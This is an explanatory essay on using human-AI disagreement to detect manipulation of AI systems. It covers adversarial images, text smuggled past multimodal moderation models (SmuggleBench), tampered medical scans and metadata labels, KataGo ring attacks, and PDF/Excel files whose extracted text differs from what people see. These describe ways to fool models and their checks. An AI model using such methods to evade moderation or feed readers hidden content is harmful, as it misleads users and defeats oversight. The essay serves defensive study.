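Veerabadran and colleagues tested the effects of much smaller changes, with ε between 2 and 16, and set no time limit. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two almost identical versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given category. In some trials the category was unrelated to the photograph's subject. For example, participants chose which of two versions of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. The obvious content of the picture gave them no basis for choosing, so even a faint influence from the changes could show up.

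People's choices leaned in the attacker's direction, by an average of between 3 and 5 percentage points above chance in one experiment and between 5 and 7 in the other two. In the last experiment, at an ε of just 2, people followed the alteration 52% of the time, while a neural network that had played no part in designing it did so 85.3% of the time. Since guessing gives 50%, these rates are what we would expect if the alteration determined 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's, and the rest were random.

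Participants made few mistakes when they had to classify a single altered image, even at an ε of 16. A lean this small would rarely change a reviewer's answer about what a picture shows. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that it could matter if someone used it on a large population, for example to make a politician look more trustworthy, but they tested only object categories.

### Attacks that carry over to people

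The alterations in these experiments came from models that process images rather differently from people. Attackers could fool people more effectively by using a model whose weaknesses are closer to ours. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used networks trained partly on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. This makes a network harder to fool with tiny changes, so an attack on it has to use features more meaningful to people.

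The researchers showed people each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest alteration tested in detail, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers designed alterations to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size designed using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

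These results are much stronger than the earlier ones, and viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. The changes to the images were small compared with the usual difference between two photographs, but not invisible. Spread evenly, they would move every pixel value by about 8% of its full range. A reviewer with several seconds to look might notice something odd, but the study did not test that. It is also debatable whether a person who now sees a dog has been fooled or is correctly describing a picture that has become dog-like. In both cases, an alarm triggered by disagreement between people and models would not go off if the model also answered "dog".

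Adversarially trained models still categorize some images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested four of these models on 1,008 images, each generated to make two of the models choose different categories. People then chose between the same two categories. Each model matched individual people's answers about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of other people matched those answers at least 85% of the time.

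The 50% average is uninformative by itself, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image and exactly one of them had to match each person. However, none of the four classifiers matched people noticeably more often than the others, so none reliably agreed with people when the classifiers disagreed. For many images, people agree with each other on an answer that differs from one of these classifiers' answers. An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm has to find images where people don't consistently disagree with the classifier.

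An attacker can't tell from an alteration's success against several models whether people will notice it. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, found little relation between how hard an alteration was for people to notice and how many of four other models it fooled. An attacker who expects a human check would therefore probably also have to test images on people, which is slower and more expensive than testing them on models.

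### Messages that people can read and models miss

In content moderation, the attacker often wants people to see something that the model misses. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this adversarial smuggling in *Making MLLMs Blind*. Their benchmark, SmuggleBench, has 1,700 images with harmful text, 1,100 from the web and 600 synthetic. Three annotators checked every image, and the researchers kept an image only if at least two annotators read the same text in it.

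The benchmark separates two ways a model can fail. In "perceptual blindness", which covers 1,400 of the images, the model doesn't extract the text. It might describe a forest where a person reads a threat. In "reasoning blockade", which covers the other 300, the text is legible but the model misses its harmful meaning because the surroundings look innocent.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL. The share of harmful images that the models called safe, averaged over nine kinds of disguise, ranged from 84.5% for Gemini to 98.6% for GPT-5. The paper's summary puts these rates above 90%, which is true of four of the six models. Size made little difference among the Qwen models, with a rate of 90.4% for the largest and 91.9% for the smallest.

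The models extracted the harmful text from the perceptual images only 10% to 23% of the time on average. They extracted it from the reasoning images 45% to 64% of the time, yet still called at least 83% of the reasoning images safe. Better text recognition would therefore help with the perceptual images but do little for the reasoning images.

Two defences helped but had drawbacks. One was a prompt that made the largest Qwen model examine the image in stages. The other was fine-tuning (further training) an older, smaller Qwen model on half of the benchmark together with safe images. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the published rates.

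| Model and defence | Harmful images caught | Safe images flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard prompt | 9.6% | 1.5% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, staged prompt | 16.8% | 4.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before fine-tuning | 5.0% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after fine-tuning | 86.5% | 8.2% | 10.5 |

The staged prompt caught more harmful images, but each warning became weaker evidence of harm. Fine-tuning looks far better, although the model's success at extracting the hidden text rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%. Li and colleagues infer that the model mostly learned what these images look like. If so, it might do much worse on disguises it wasn't trained on.

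Adding a person would give a much stronger signal. If a reviewer read every hidden message and correctly cleared every safe image, the reviewer and the largest Qwen model, with its standard prompt, would disagree on 90.4% of the smuggled images and 1.5% of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 60. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers had already removed images that people struggled to read.

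The calculation also leaves out harmful images that nobody disguised. SmuggleBench counts messy handwriting as one of its nine disguises, but a model may miss a threat written in bad handwriting even if its author wasn't trying to evade moderation. A person's reading of the threat is enough to justify removing the image, but the disagreement between the person and the model doesn't establish that anyone meant to deceive the model.

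### How far the gap has closed

The models tested on SmuggleBench are now at least a generation old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results on questions that people find easy. Its benchmark has 544 questions, grouped in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

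The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the test required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score on that measure, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Weaker models were far less reliable, and one scored only 18.6%. A company that moderates millions of images may well prefer a cheaper model, so the top scores could overstate the reliability it would get.

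Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The questions therefore aren't a random sample of easy tasks, and leading models probably do better on ordinary images than these scores suggest.

The single-try score matters for an alarm because each mistake on an untouched image is a false alarm. If the person is always right, an error rate of 2% to 4% limits the likelihood ratio to between 25 and 50. The best of the four adversarially trained classifiers described above labels 79.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, which would limit the ratio to about 5. The two tests are too different for a close comparison (the classifier has to choose among 1,000 categories, many of them obscure), but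 disagreement with the adversarially trained classifier is clearly weaker evidence of manipulation.

In the consistency results, the five best models could solve every family of questions when given four tries, so their remaining failures were mostly lapses. Asking the model again before raising an alarm takes little effort and should remove some disagreements that manipulation didn't cause. A manipulated image might be more likely to produce the same wrong answer each time, although Kelly and colleagues did not test any manipulated images.

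### A person for every image

A disagreement alarm compares a person's answer with a model's, so a person has to look at every image it covers. Sending people only the images that the model flags as suspicious, as many moderation systems might, would miss smuggled images, because the model classifies those as safe. Reviewing a million images at five seconds each would take nearly 1,400 hours of human work.

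Checking a random sample takes less work. If people look at 1% of images, the hit rate and the false alarm rate both fall to a hundredth, so an alarm is as informative as it would be if they checked every image. Because 99% of attacks go unchecked, sampling can't stop most of them, but it is a reasonable way to find out whether someone is attacking a system. Full checking makes more sense for small numbers of important images, though the reviewer must be able to read them, which is much harder with a tampered medical scan than with a photograph of a panda.

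Better models make each of those human checks more useful because the models disagree with people about fewer untouched images. If they disagreed about 0.3% of untouched images instead of 3%, the likelihood ratio would be ten times higher. Human mistakes will eventually limit this improvement, since they cause disagreements however good the model is.

This improvement depends on the hit rate staying the same. The experiments by Gaziv and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it will, because the network that was harder to fool also worked better for designing images that mislead people. If models come to read images more as people do, honest disagreements should become rarer, but an attack that fools the model may also be more likely to fool the person checking it.

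## Medical scans read by radiologists and AI

Tampering is harder to spot in a medical scan than in a photo of an animal. Most people can tell a panda from a gibbon at a glance, but it may take a biopsy or years of follow-up to learn whether a pale patch on a mammogram is a tumour. But radiologists and AI systems routinely read the same scans, and hospitals record what later happened to the patients, so medicine is one of the few fields where researchers can measure how often readers disagree without any manipulation, and which of them was right.

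### Mammograms with tumours added or removed

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested a diagnostic model and five radiologists on mammograms that had been altered to change what they appeared to show. The researchers used 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They first trained the model to distinguish images with cancer from images without it.

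They altered the images with generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. This trains the generator to make more convincing images. One generator inserted cancerous-looking tissue into clear mammograms, and another removed cancerous tissue from mammograms of women with cancer.

On untouched test images, the model correctly classified 44 of 74 with cancer and 319 of 364 without it. After the generators altered those 363 correctly classified images, the model's answer changed on 251 of them (69.1%). Removing a tumour changed the answer more often (42 of 44 images) than inserting one (209 of 319).

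All the radiologists specialised in breast imaging. They labelled each image as real, not real or unsure. In the main test they judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 training examples, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two. Afterwards they took a second test with 440 new images. The table counts an "unsure" answer about a real image as a false alarm.

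| Radiologist's experience | Altered images recognised, before training | After training | False alarms on real images, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 6% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 39% | 35% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 17% | 22% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that training showed promise. It clearly helped the radiologist with 12 years of experience, but the one with 13 years mostly became more suspicious of all images, and the least experienced ended up doubting real images more often than altered ones. On average, the likelihood ratio fell from 2.7 to 2.2, so a radiologist's suspicion became slightly weaker evidence of tampering.

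Before the main test, the radiologists judged 100 images without knowing that all were real. They failed to recognise 29% of these as real, compared with 17% of the real images in the main test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing altered images helped the radiologists recognise real ones. In a hospital, where nearly every scan is genuine, radiologists would have few altered images to learn from.

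### Noticing a fake and disagreeing with a diagnosis

The radiologists in this study never made a diagnosis, so the results don't show how often disagreement with the model would expose a fake image. A radiologist might suspect that an image is fake but still agree with the model that it shows a tumour, or accept it as genuine but disagree about what it shows.

If an attacker adds faint noise to a breast scan, the breast looks the same to a radiologist, who can still contradict the model. But if the attacker changes the anatomy by inserting a tumour that fools both the radiologist and the model, both will report cancer, and there will be no disagreement to reveal the manipulation.

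A study led by Mickael Tordjman suggests that radiologists often believe fabricated findings. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, their diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both synthetic and real X-rays. They presumably saw the conditions the synthetic images were meant to show, and a competent diagnostic model would probably have detected them too.

Blind readings matter here too, because radiologists who have seen the AI's answer may not disagree with it even when its error is visible. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer. On those 14, sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 32% higher for radiologists working without the AI than for those using it.

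### Who recognises synthetic scans?

Tordjman's study also tested whether radiologists and general-purpose AI models could recognise synthetic X-rays. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 17 radiologists from six countries took part. They first rated the technical quality of images, some of which ChatGPT had generated, without knowing the study's purpose. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they distinguished these from real ones with an average accuracy of 75%.

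Individual radiologists scored between 58% and 92%. JUCM gives the four models' scores as 85% for GPT-4o, 83% for GPT-5, 59% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes as a limitation that GPT-4o had also generated the images, which gave it an unusual advantage. On chest X-rays from a different generator, the radiologists scored 62% to 78% and the models 52% to 89%. These ranges don't show whether people and models missed the same images.

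Images from newer generators seem harder to detect, especially when they are based on a real scan. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed 320 real X-rays with synthetic ones from two recent models. Four radiologists judged them without knowing how many were synthetic. They recognised 56.1% of the images generated from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on another person's normal X-ray. They also called 7.6% of the real images synthetic, so they were 7.4 times as likely to call an image synthetic if it was generated from text alone as if it was real, and 4.5 times as likely if it was based on an X-ray. An attacker altering a patient's record would probably start from a real scan.

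Some real scans are more likely than others to be mistaken for synthetic ones. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists made this mistake with images that showed pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips. Poor image quality also misled them. If a hospital acted on such suspicions, patients with implanted devices would face more unnecessary checks.

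General-purpose models also often fail to tell real scans from edited ones. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) built a collection of chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, with 30,000 real images, 30,000 with lesions added and 30,000 with lesions removed. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of four general models tested, averaged 69.2% accuracy, even with written clues about what to look for. A detector trained on the collection reached 99.2%.

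When Chen and colleagues left four of the ten editing programs out of the training data, the detector's error rate rose nearly eightfold, from 0.8% to 6.1%. An attacker who knows which editing programs a detector has learned can use a different one.

An attacker may be able to mislead a model without changing the image. Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Text Over Image*, asked models whether medical images were real while changing one field in the accompanying record. Labelling the images as AI-edited in the source field reduced accuracy on authentic images by 61.1% on average. On one set of chest X-rays, the medical model MedGemma-27B went from recognising 97.6% of the real images as real to recognising none.

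A label naming a hospital as the source had a smaller effect in the other direction. With it, Gemini 3 Flash caught 12% of edited children's chest X-rays, down from 19%. Someone who can alter the record could therefore use a false label to make a genuine scan look suspicious or to help an edited one go undetected.

Telling the models to ignore the label did little, with accuracy as low as 1.8% on cases where the label had changed a model's answer. Chiu and colleagues got much better results by having the model judge the image without the record and replacing suspicious fields with "Unknown". This raised MedGemma-27B's accuracy on the affected cases to as much as 99.8%.

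### Disagreement about untouched scans

Breast screening gives the best measure of ordinary disagreement, because many programmes already have two people read each mammogram. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, the case may go to arbitration, where one or more further readers decide. Germany uses a consensus conference that includes the original readers and a senior radiologist.

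Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from two English screening centres to test what would happen if AI replaced the second reader. At centre 1, which sends cases to arbitration only when the readers disagree, two human readers had disagreed on 891 of 23,019 women (3.9%), while the first reader and the AI disagreed on 2,158 (9.4%).

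The disagreement rate between human readers is probably too low as a baseline, because the second readers were apparently not blinded to the first readers' decisions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a related study of five UK services, lists four as unblinded, and centre 1 seems to be one of them.

In the arbitration test, pairs of readers saw the human's and the AI's decisions. Across the two centres, they correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall. They also overruled it on 93 women with cancer. Doctors had originally found 13 of these cancers at that screening. Another 28 appeared before the next screening, about three years later, when the other 52 were found.

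Not all 93 were clear mistakes by the arbitrators. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who examined the mark and found nothing there had good reason to reject it, even though the woman had cancer.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) counted disagreements in both directions. Two radiologists read each of 15,356 mammograms without seeing the AI's result, and a consensus conference reviewed every case that either radiologist or the AI flagged. Subtracting the published totals gives the groups below.

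| Who flagged the mammogram | Women | Cancers found | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 861 | 10 | 1.2% |
| At least one radiologist, but not the AI | 1,041 | 13 | 1.2% |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 92 | 25.4% |

The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 1,902 women, or 12.4%. Neither side was more likely to be right in these cases, so a rule that always favoured one would have missed cancers. But all nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a low-risk type, while the 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which are more aggressive.

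Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues' *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a much larger German study, found a greater imbalance. The software tagged some scans as normal and others as highly suspicious, and it showed an alert if a radiologist judged a highly suspicious scan to be normal. Among 260,739 women screened with AI support, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts shown. In the other direction, 8,032 scans that the software had tagged as normal went to a consensus conference, which led to only 20 cancer diagnoses.

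The 204 cancers don't include any found later among the 1,156 dismissed alerts. *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk with Initial Concordance* (Hall, 2025) describes a Korean study of 82,899 women that suggests some dismissed flags matter. Compared with women flagged by neither the AI nor the radiologist, women flagged only by the AI were 2.3 times as likely to develop breast cancer within five years, and women flagged only by the radiologist were 15% more likely.

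Disagreement is much more common when readers have to give a detailed answer. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on the presence, number, size and location of lung nodules. The AI and the reports differed in some way on 546 of 650 scans (84%). A specialist who reviewed the differences sided with the original report in all but two. An alarm for manipulation triggered by any such difference would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2.

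### Disagreements for each tampered scan

Suppose, as an example, that someone has tampered with one mammogram in 10,000. A hospital that reads 100,000 mammograms would then have 10 tampered ones and, at centre 1's rate of disagreement, about 9,370 disagreements over untouched ones. If tampering always caused a disagreement, the hospital would investigate about 940 disagreements for each tampered mammogram.

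The results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that tampering would make the model and radiologists disagree only about half the time. The altered images fooled the model in 69% of cases, and radiologists missed the alteration in 54% on average. If radiologists believe the alterations they miss and give the original diagnosis when they notice one, and if the model and the radiologists are fooled independently, they would disagree on about 48% of altered images. The true rate is probably lower, because a very convincing tumour is likely to fool both.

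| Source of the disagreement rate | Disagreement on untouched scans | Cases investigated per tampered scan found, if all cause disagreement | If half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues, centre 1 | 9.4% | 940 | 1,880 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 12.4% | 1,240 | 2,480 |
| Eisemann and colleagues, strong disagreements only | 3.9% | 390 | 790 |

The last row counts only the alerts shown and the "normal" scans sent to a conference. An alarm limited to these would trigger fewer investigations but would probably miss more tampering. If tampering affected one mammogram in 1,000 instead, all the figures would fall to about a tenth.

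Screening services already arbitrate many of these disagreements to decide whether to recall the woman, but the arbitrators aren't trying to find out whether someone altered the image. When they overrule an AI that was fooled by a fake tumour, the case looks like the thousands of others in which the AI was wrong. If a separate check for tampering took ten minutes, the 1,880 checks needed to find one tampered scan would take over 300 hours. Such a check might be worthwhile for a disputed insurance claim or a patient with a known enemy, but hardly for routine screening.

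An attacker who expects arbitration would do better to remove a tumour than to add one. A woman whose scan shows an inserted tumour returns for more imaging if everyone is fooled, and the new scans don't show the tumour. If a removal fools everyone, both readers call the mammogram clear and nobody checks it again. Centre 2 in the English study arbitrates every recall, even when the readers agree, but neither centre arbitrates clear results on which they agree. Removal also fooled Zhou and colleagues' model more often than insertion did.

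Checking the file itself would avoid this weakness. RSNA recommends attaching a cryptographic signature to each image at capture, so that a hospital can later detect any change. A computer can check the signature on every scan, including those the readers agree on. This check can't detect changes made before the signature was attached, and people and models would still have to detect problems in unsigned scans already in the archive.

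## Go positions that amateurs judge better than a superhuman program

In the German study where both radiologists read without the AI's result, the AI and the radiologists were about equally likely to be right when they disagreed. In Go, the best programs are so much stronger than people that a person who disagrees with one is nearly always wrong. But in 2022 researchers found a kind of position that these programs misjudge and many amateurs could probably read correctly. Such positions are a good test of whether disagreement from a much weaker human can still be a useful warning.

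### The rules needed here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group that can't avoid capture is dead, even while still on the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

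When two opposing groups are locked together and neither has two eyes, often only one can survive. Players count liberties to see which. Suppose a black group has five liberties and the white stones around it have eight. White needs five moves to capture and Black needs eight, so White wins the race even if Black moves first. Some races are much harder to count, but a beginner can learn to count the simple ones.

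### A weak player that beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move. The researchers estimated that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

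The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's internal values. The adversary first played against an early version of KataGo, and as it began to win, they switched to stronger versions and then to deeper search.

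The first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing at a moment when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary the win. Wang and colleagues say that a person might well have passed there too, so a human check might have missed this attack. They blocked the trick and repeated the training, which produced a different attack:

1. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones.
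2. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
3. KataGo doesn't defend the ring in time, and the adversary captures it and wins the game.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet it plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server.

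David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is alive, which fails on large rings. For example, if the network adds up liberties by passing counts from stone to stone, it might count the same liberties repeatedly around a ring. Wang and colleagues edited a position from a real game, changing the colour of one stone to break the ring without changing the liberty counts, the fate of any group or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, which supports the idea that the ring itself matters.

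Checking a position with another Go program may not help. People have used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so programs from different developers make the same error.

### What a person can see, and when

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the adversary captured the ring.

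For much of that time the estimate was reasonable. An expert on the team analysed one game in which the adversary opened with poor moves, and a strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage. The adversary began the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring and won by a huge margin at any point before move 189. The expert thought that any human playing at KataGo's usual level would easily find the saving moves, and that even someone with a few months' experience might.

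A person and KataGo could therefore agree about who was ahead while disagreeing about whether the ring needed defending. In 25 of the adversary's wins against the version with less search, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of about six moves before the capture. If a reviewer compared only their predictions of the winner, most disagreements would appear during those few moves, when the game was already lost. Asking whether the group was safe could reveal a disagreement dozens of moves earlier.

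It is uncertain how often amateurs would spot the manoeuvre, because the researchers relied on expert analysis and games against the adversary and did not test amateurs on a set of positions. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, said a human would find it "easy to spot", according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*, but someone who already knows the trick may overestimate how visible it is.

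### People who used the method themselves

Pelrine, an amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available there. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each.

In further games against the program on the server, Pelrine gave it a head start of three, five and then nine stones, and won every time. A human professional given nine extra stones would almost certainly beat any opponent. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start against KataGo in July 2026 and won 2–1, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

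These results support the claim that people can understand the weakness, since Pelrine had to recognise the right positions without KataGo's evaluations. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes the strategy as simple enough to teach to a person, and says the positions it produces rarely occur in human games. When they do occur, they can arise without anyone intending them, so a person who correctly warns that a ring is in danger has found an error by KataGo but hasn't shown that the opponent set a trap.

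### Repairs that did not hold

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

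Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own, and found new attacks that beat them all. For the first defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

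| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The repairs made attacks harder. For example, *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same team, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. But a human expert could still reproduce several of the attacks.

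In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that learning one ring position doesn't protect the program from the next, because rings differ in size, in their eyes, in the liberties of the groups around them and in many other ways. Rings are also rare in self-play, so the network gets little practice with them. A new adversary probably finds and exploits one or two of the remaining flaws without discovering the others.

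In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Someone who had learned only to count liberties around rings would miss this attack because it doesn't involve rings, although they could check for repetition just as mechanically once they thought to look.

There seems to be no published attack on a KataGo network newer than May 2024, so it is unknown whether the current ones are still vulnerable. KataGo's self-play began moving to transformer networks in August 2026, according to its training site. This may not have fixed the problem, since the earlier transformer also failed, although it was much less thoroughly trained. A network can earn a high strength rating on the site and still be open to an unusual attack, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks. The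 evidence fits Wu's description in Scientific American of strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

### Making a weaker player's objection useful

When KataGo leaves a ring undefended, an amateur watching has to decide whether the program has missed the danger or, as is usually the case, calculated further ahead. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a report on Shin's second game, says that when the AI ignores an unsettled group, its opponent can be almost certain that it has a reply ready. KataGo therefore shows the same behaviour in good play as when its blind spot leads it to neglect a ring.

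Suppose that KataGo has a serious blind spot in one position in 10,000, and that an amateur disagrees with its move in 90% of those positions and in half of the others. The likelihood ratio of a disagreement is then 1.8, and there are more than 5,500 false alarms for every blind spot found, so nobody would keep investigating the disagreements.

Now suppose the amateur objects only when they can point to a large group, count its liberties and show how the opponent will capture it. They catch 80% of the blind spots and object mistakenly in 0.1% of ordinary positions. The likelihood ratio is then 800, and there are about 12 false alarms for every blind spot caught. These rates are invented, but they show how much requiring a reason could help, even if the amateur misses a few more blind spots.

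The reason also makes each alarm easier to investigate. Another player, even one weaker than the amateur, can recount the liberties. If the count is wrong, the objection fails. Even if it is right, a stronger player may find a defence, such as capturing some of the surrounding stones, so the next step is to play out the proposed capture on a board.

Giving KataGo more time is a less reliable check. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits and let it search further. At 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them. But in five positions from games against a version that already used a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Playing out the moves that lead to the capture should work better, because KataGo usually corrects its estimate when the capture is close.

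An attacker who expected this check would look for capturing races that people also find hard to count. The adversary had no reason to do this because it only had to fool KataGo, but training against deeper search pushed it towards more complex positions. In another sample of 25 wins, against KataGo at ten million visits, the average gap between the last chance to win and the capture was about eight moves instead of six. KataGo's developer points out that some capturing races are difficult even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. An amateur's count would be much less useful in those races.

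### Tasks without a liberty count

Some other tasks have equally good checks. If a reviewer says that a spreadsheet displays $1,000 but stores 1,000,000, anyone can open the cell to check. A programmer who thinks an AI's code is wrong can supply an input that makes it fail. In both cases the person may know far less than the AI system overall, but that doesn't affect whether the objection is correct.

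A reviewer has less evidence for settling a disagreement about a mammogram than one about a Go position. A radiologist can say that the place where an AI marked a tumour looks normal, but another radiologist has to use the same kind of judgement to evaluate that claim. A biopsy would provide better evidence, but the patient would have to undergo an invasive procedure. For a long-term forecast or a choice between two business plans, there may be no comparable test until it is too late to act on the answer.

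When an answer can't be checked directly, a record of how often a reviewer's past objections were right can help. If 30% of them were right, the next one deserves attention even if the AI is more accurate overall. A less accurate judge can correct more of a system's errors than a more accurate one if its mistakes overlap less with the system's. But a record of ordinary cases may not predict how the reviewer will do against a new attack, and many organisations never find out which objections were right.

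A less expert person can also use the comparison behind feature squeezing to find a reason to object. A reviewer who couldn't diagnose a patient could still reorder the facts in the case notes and ask the AI again. A different diagnosis would be a reason to question the AI, though it wouldn't show which diagnosis was correct or that anyone had tampered with the notes.

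## PDF and Office files that give people and models different text

People can check whether they and a model received the same text from a file, without knowing anything about its subject, by comparing the displayed page with the text that reached the model. Few people can do this in practice because most services don't show users that text.

### Two routes through one file

A PDF page is mostly a list of drawing instructions, such as "draw shape 82 of this font here". A viewer can draw the shape without identifying it as the letter R. A text extractor has to output letters, so it looks up code 82 in a separate table inside the file. The PDF standard doesn't require this table to match the shapes. The separate table lets people search and copy text in unusual fonts. The format is older than the practice of feeding files to language models.

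Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are archives of parts that hold text, formulas, positions and formatting. The Office application combines these parts into what people see, hiding some content and calculating some values. Text extractors do only some of this work. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes an Excel cell that stores both a formula and its last result. Excel recalculates the formula and shows 57,299. An extractor that can't calculate passes the model the saved result, which an attacker has changed to 92,874.

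Services usually extract a file's text because the alternative, giving the model a picture of every page, costs roughly a hundred times as much by Li's estimate.

### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming, in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, give a precise definition of a faithful extraction. V(D) is the set of claims that a person can see in a document D. X(D) is the set of claims that the extractor passes to the model, and it may change from one extractor to another. The extraction should have two properties:

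- Soundness: X(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- Completeness: X(D) leaves out no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task.

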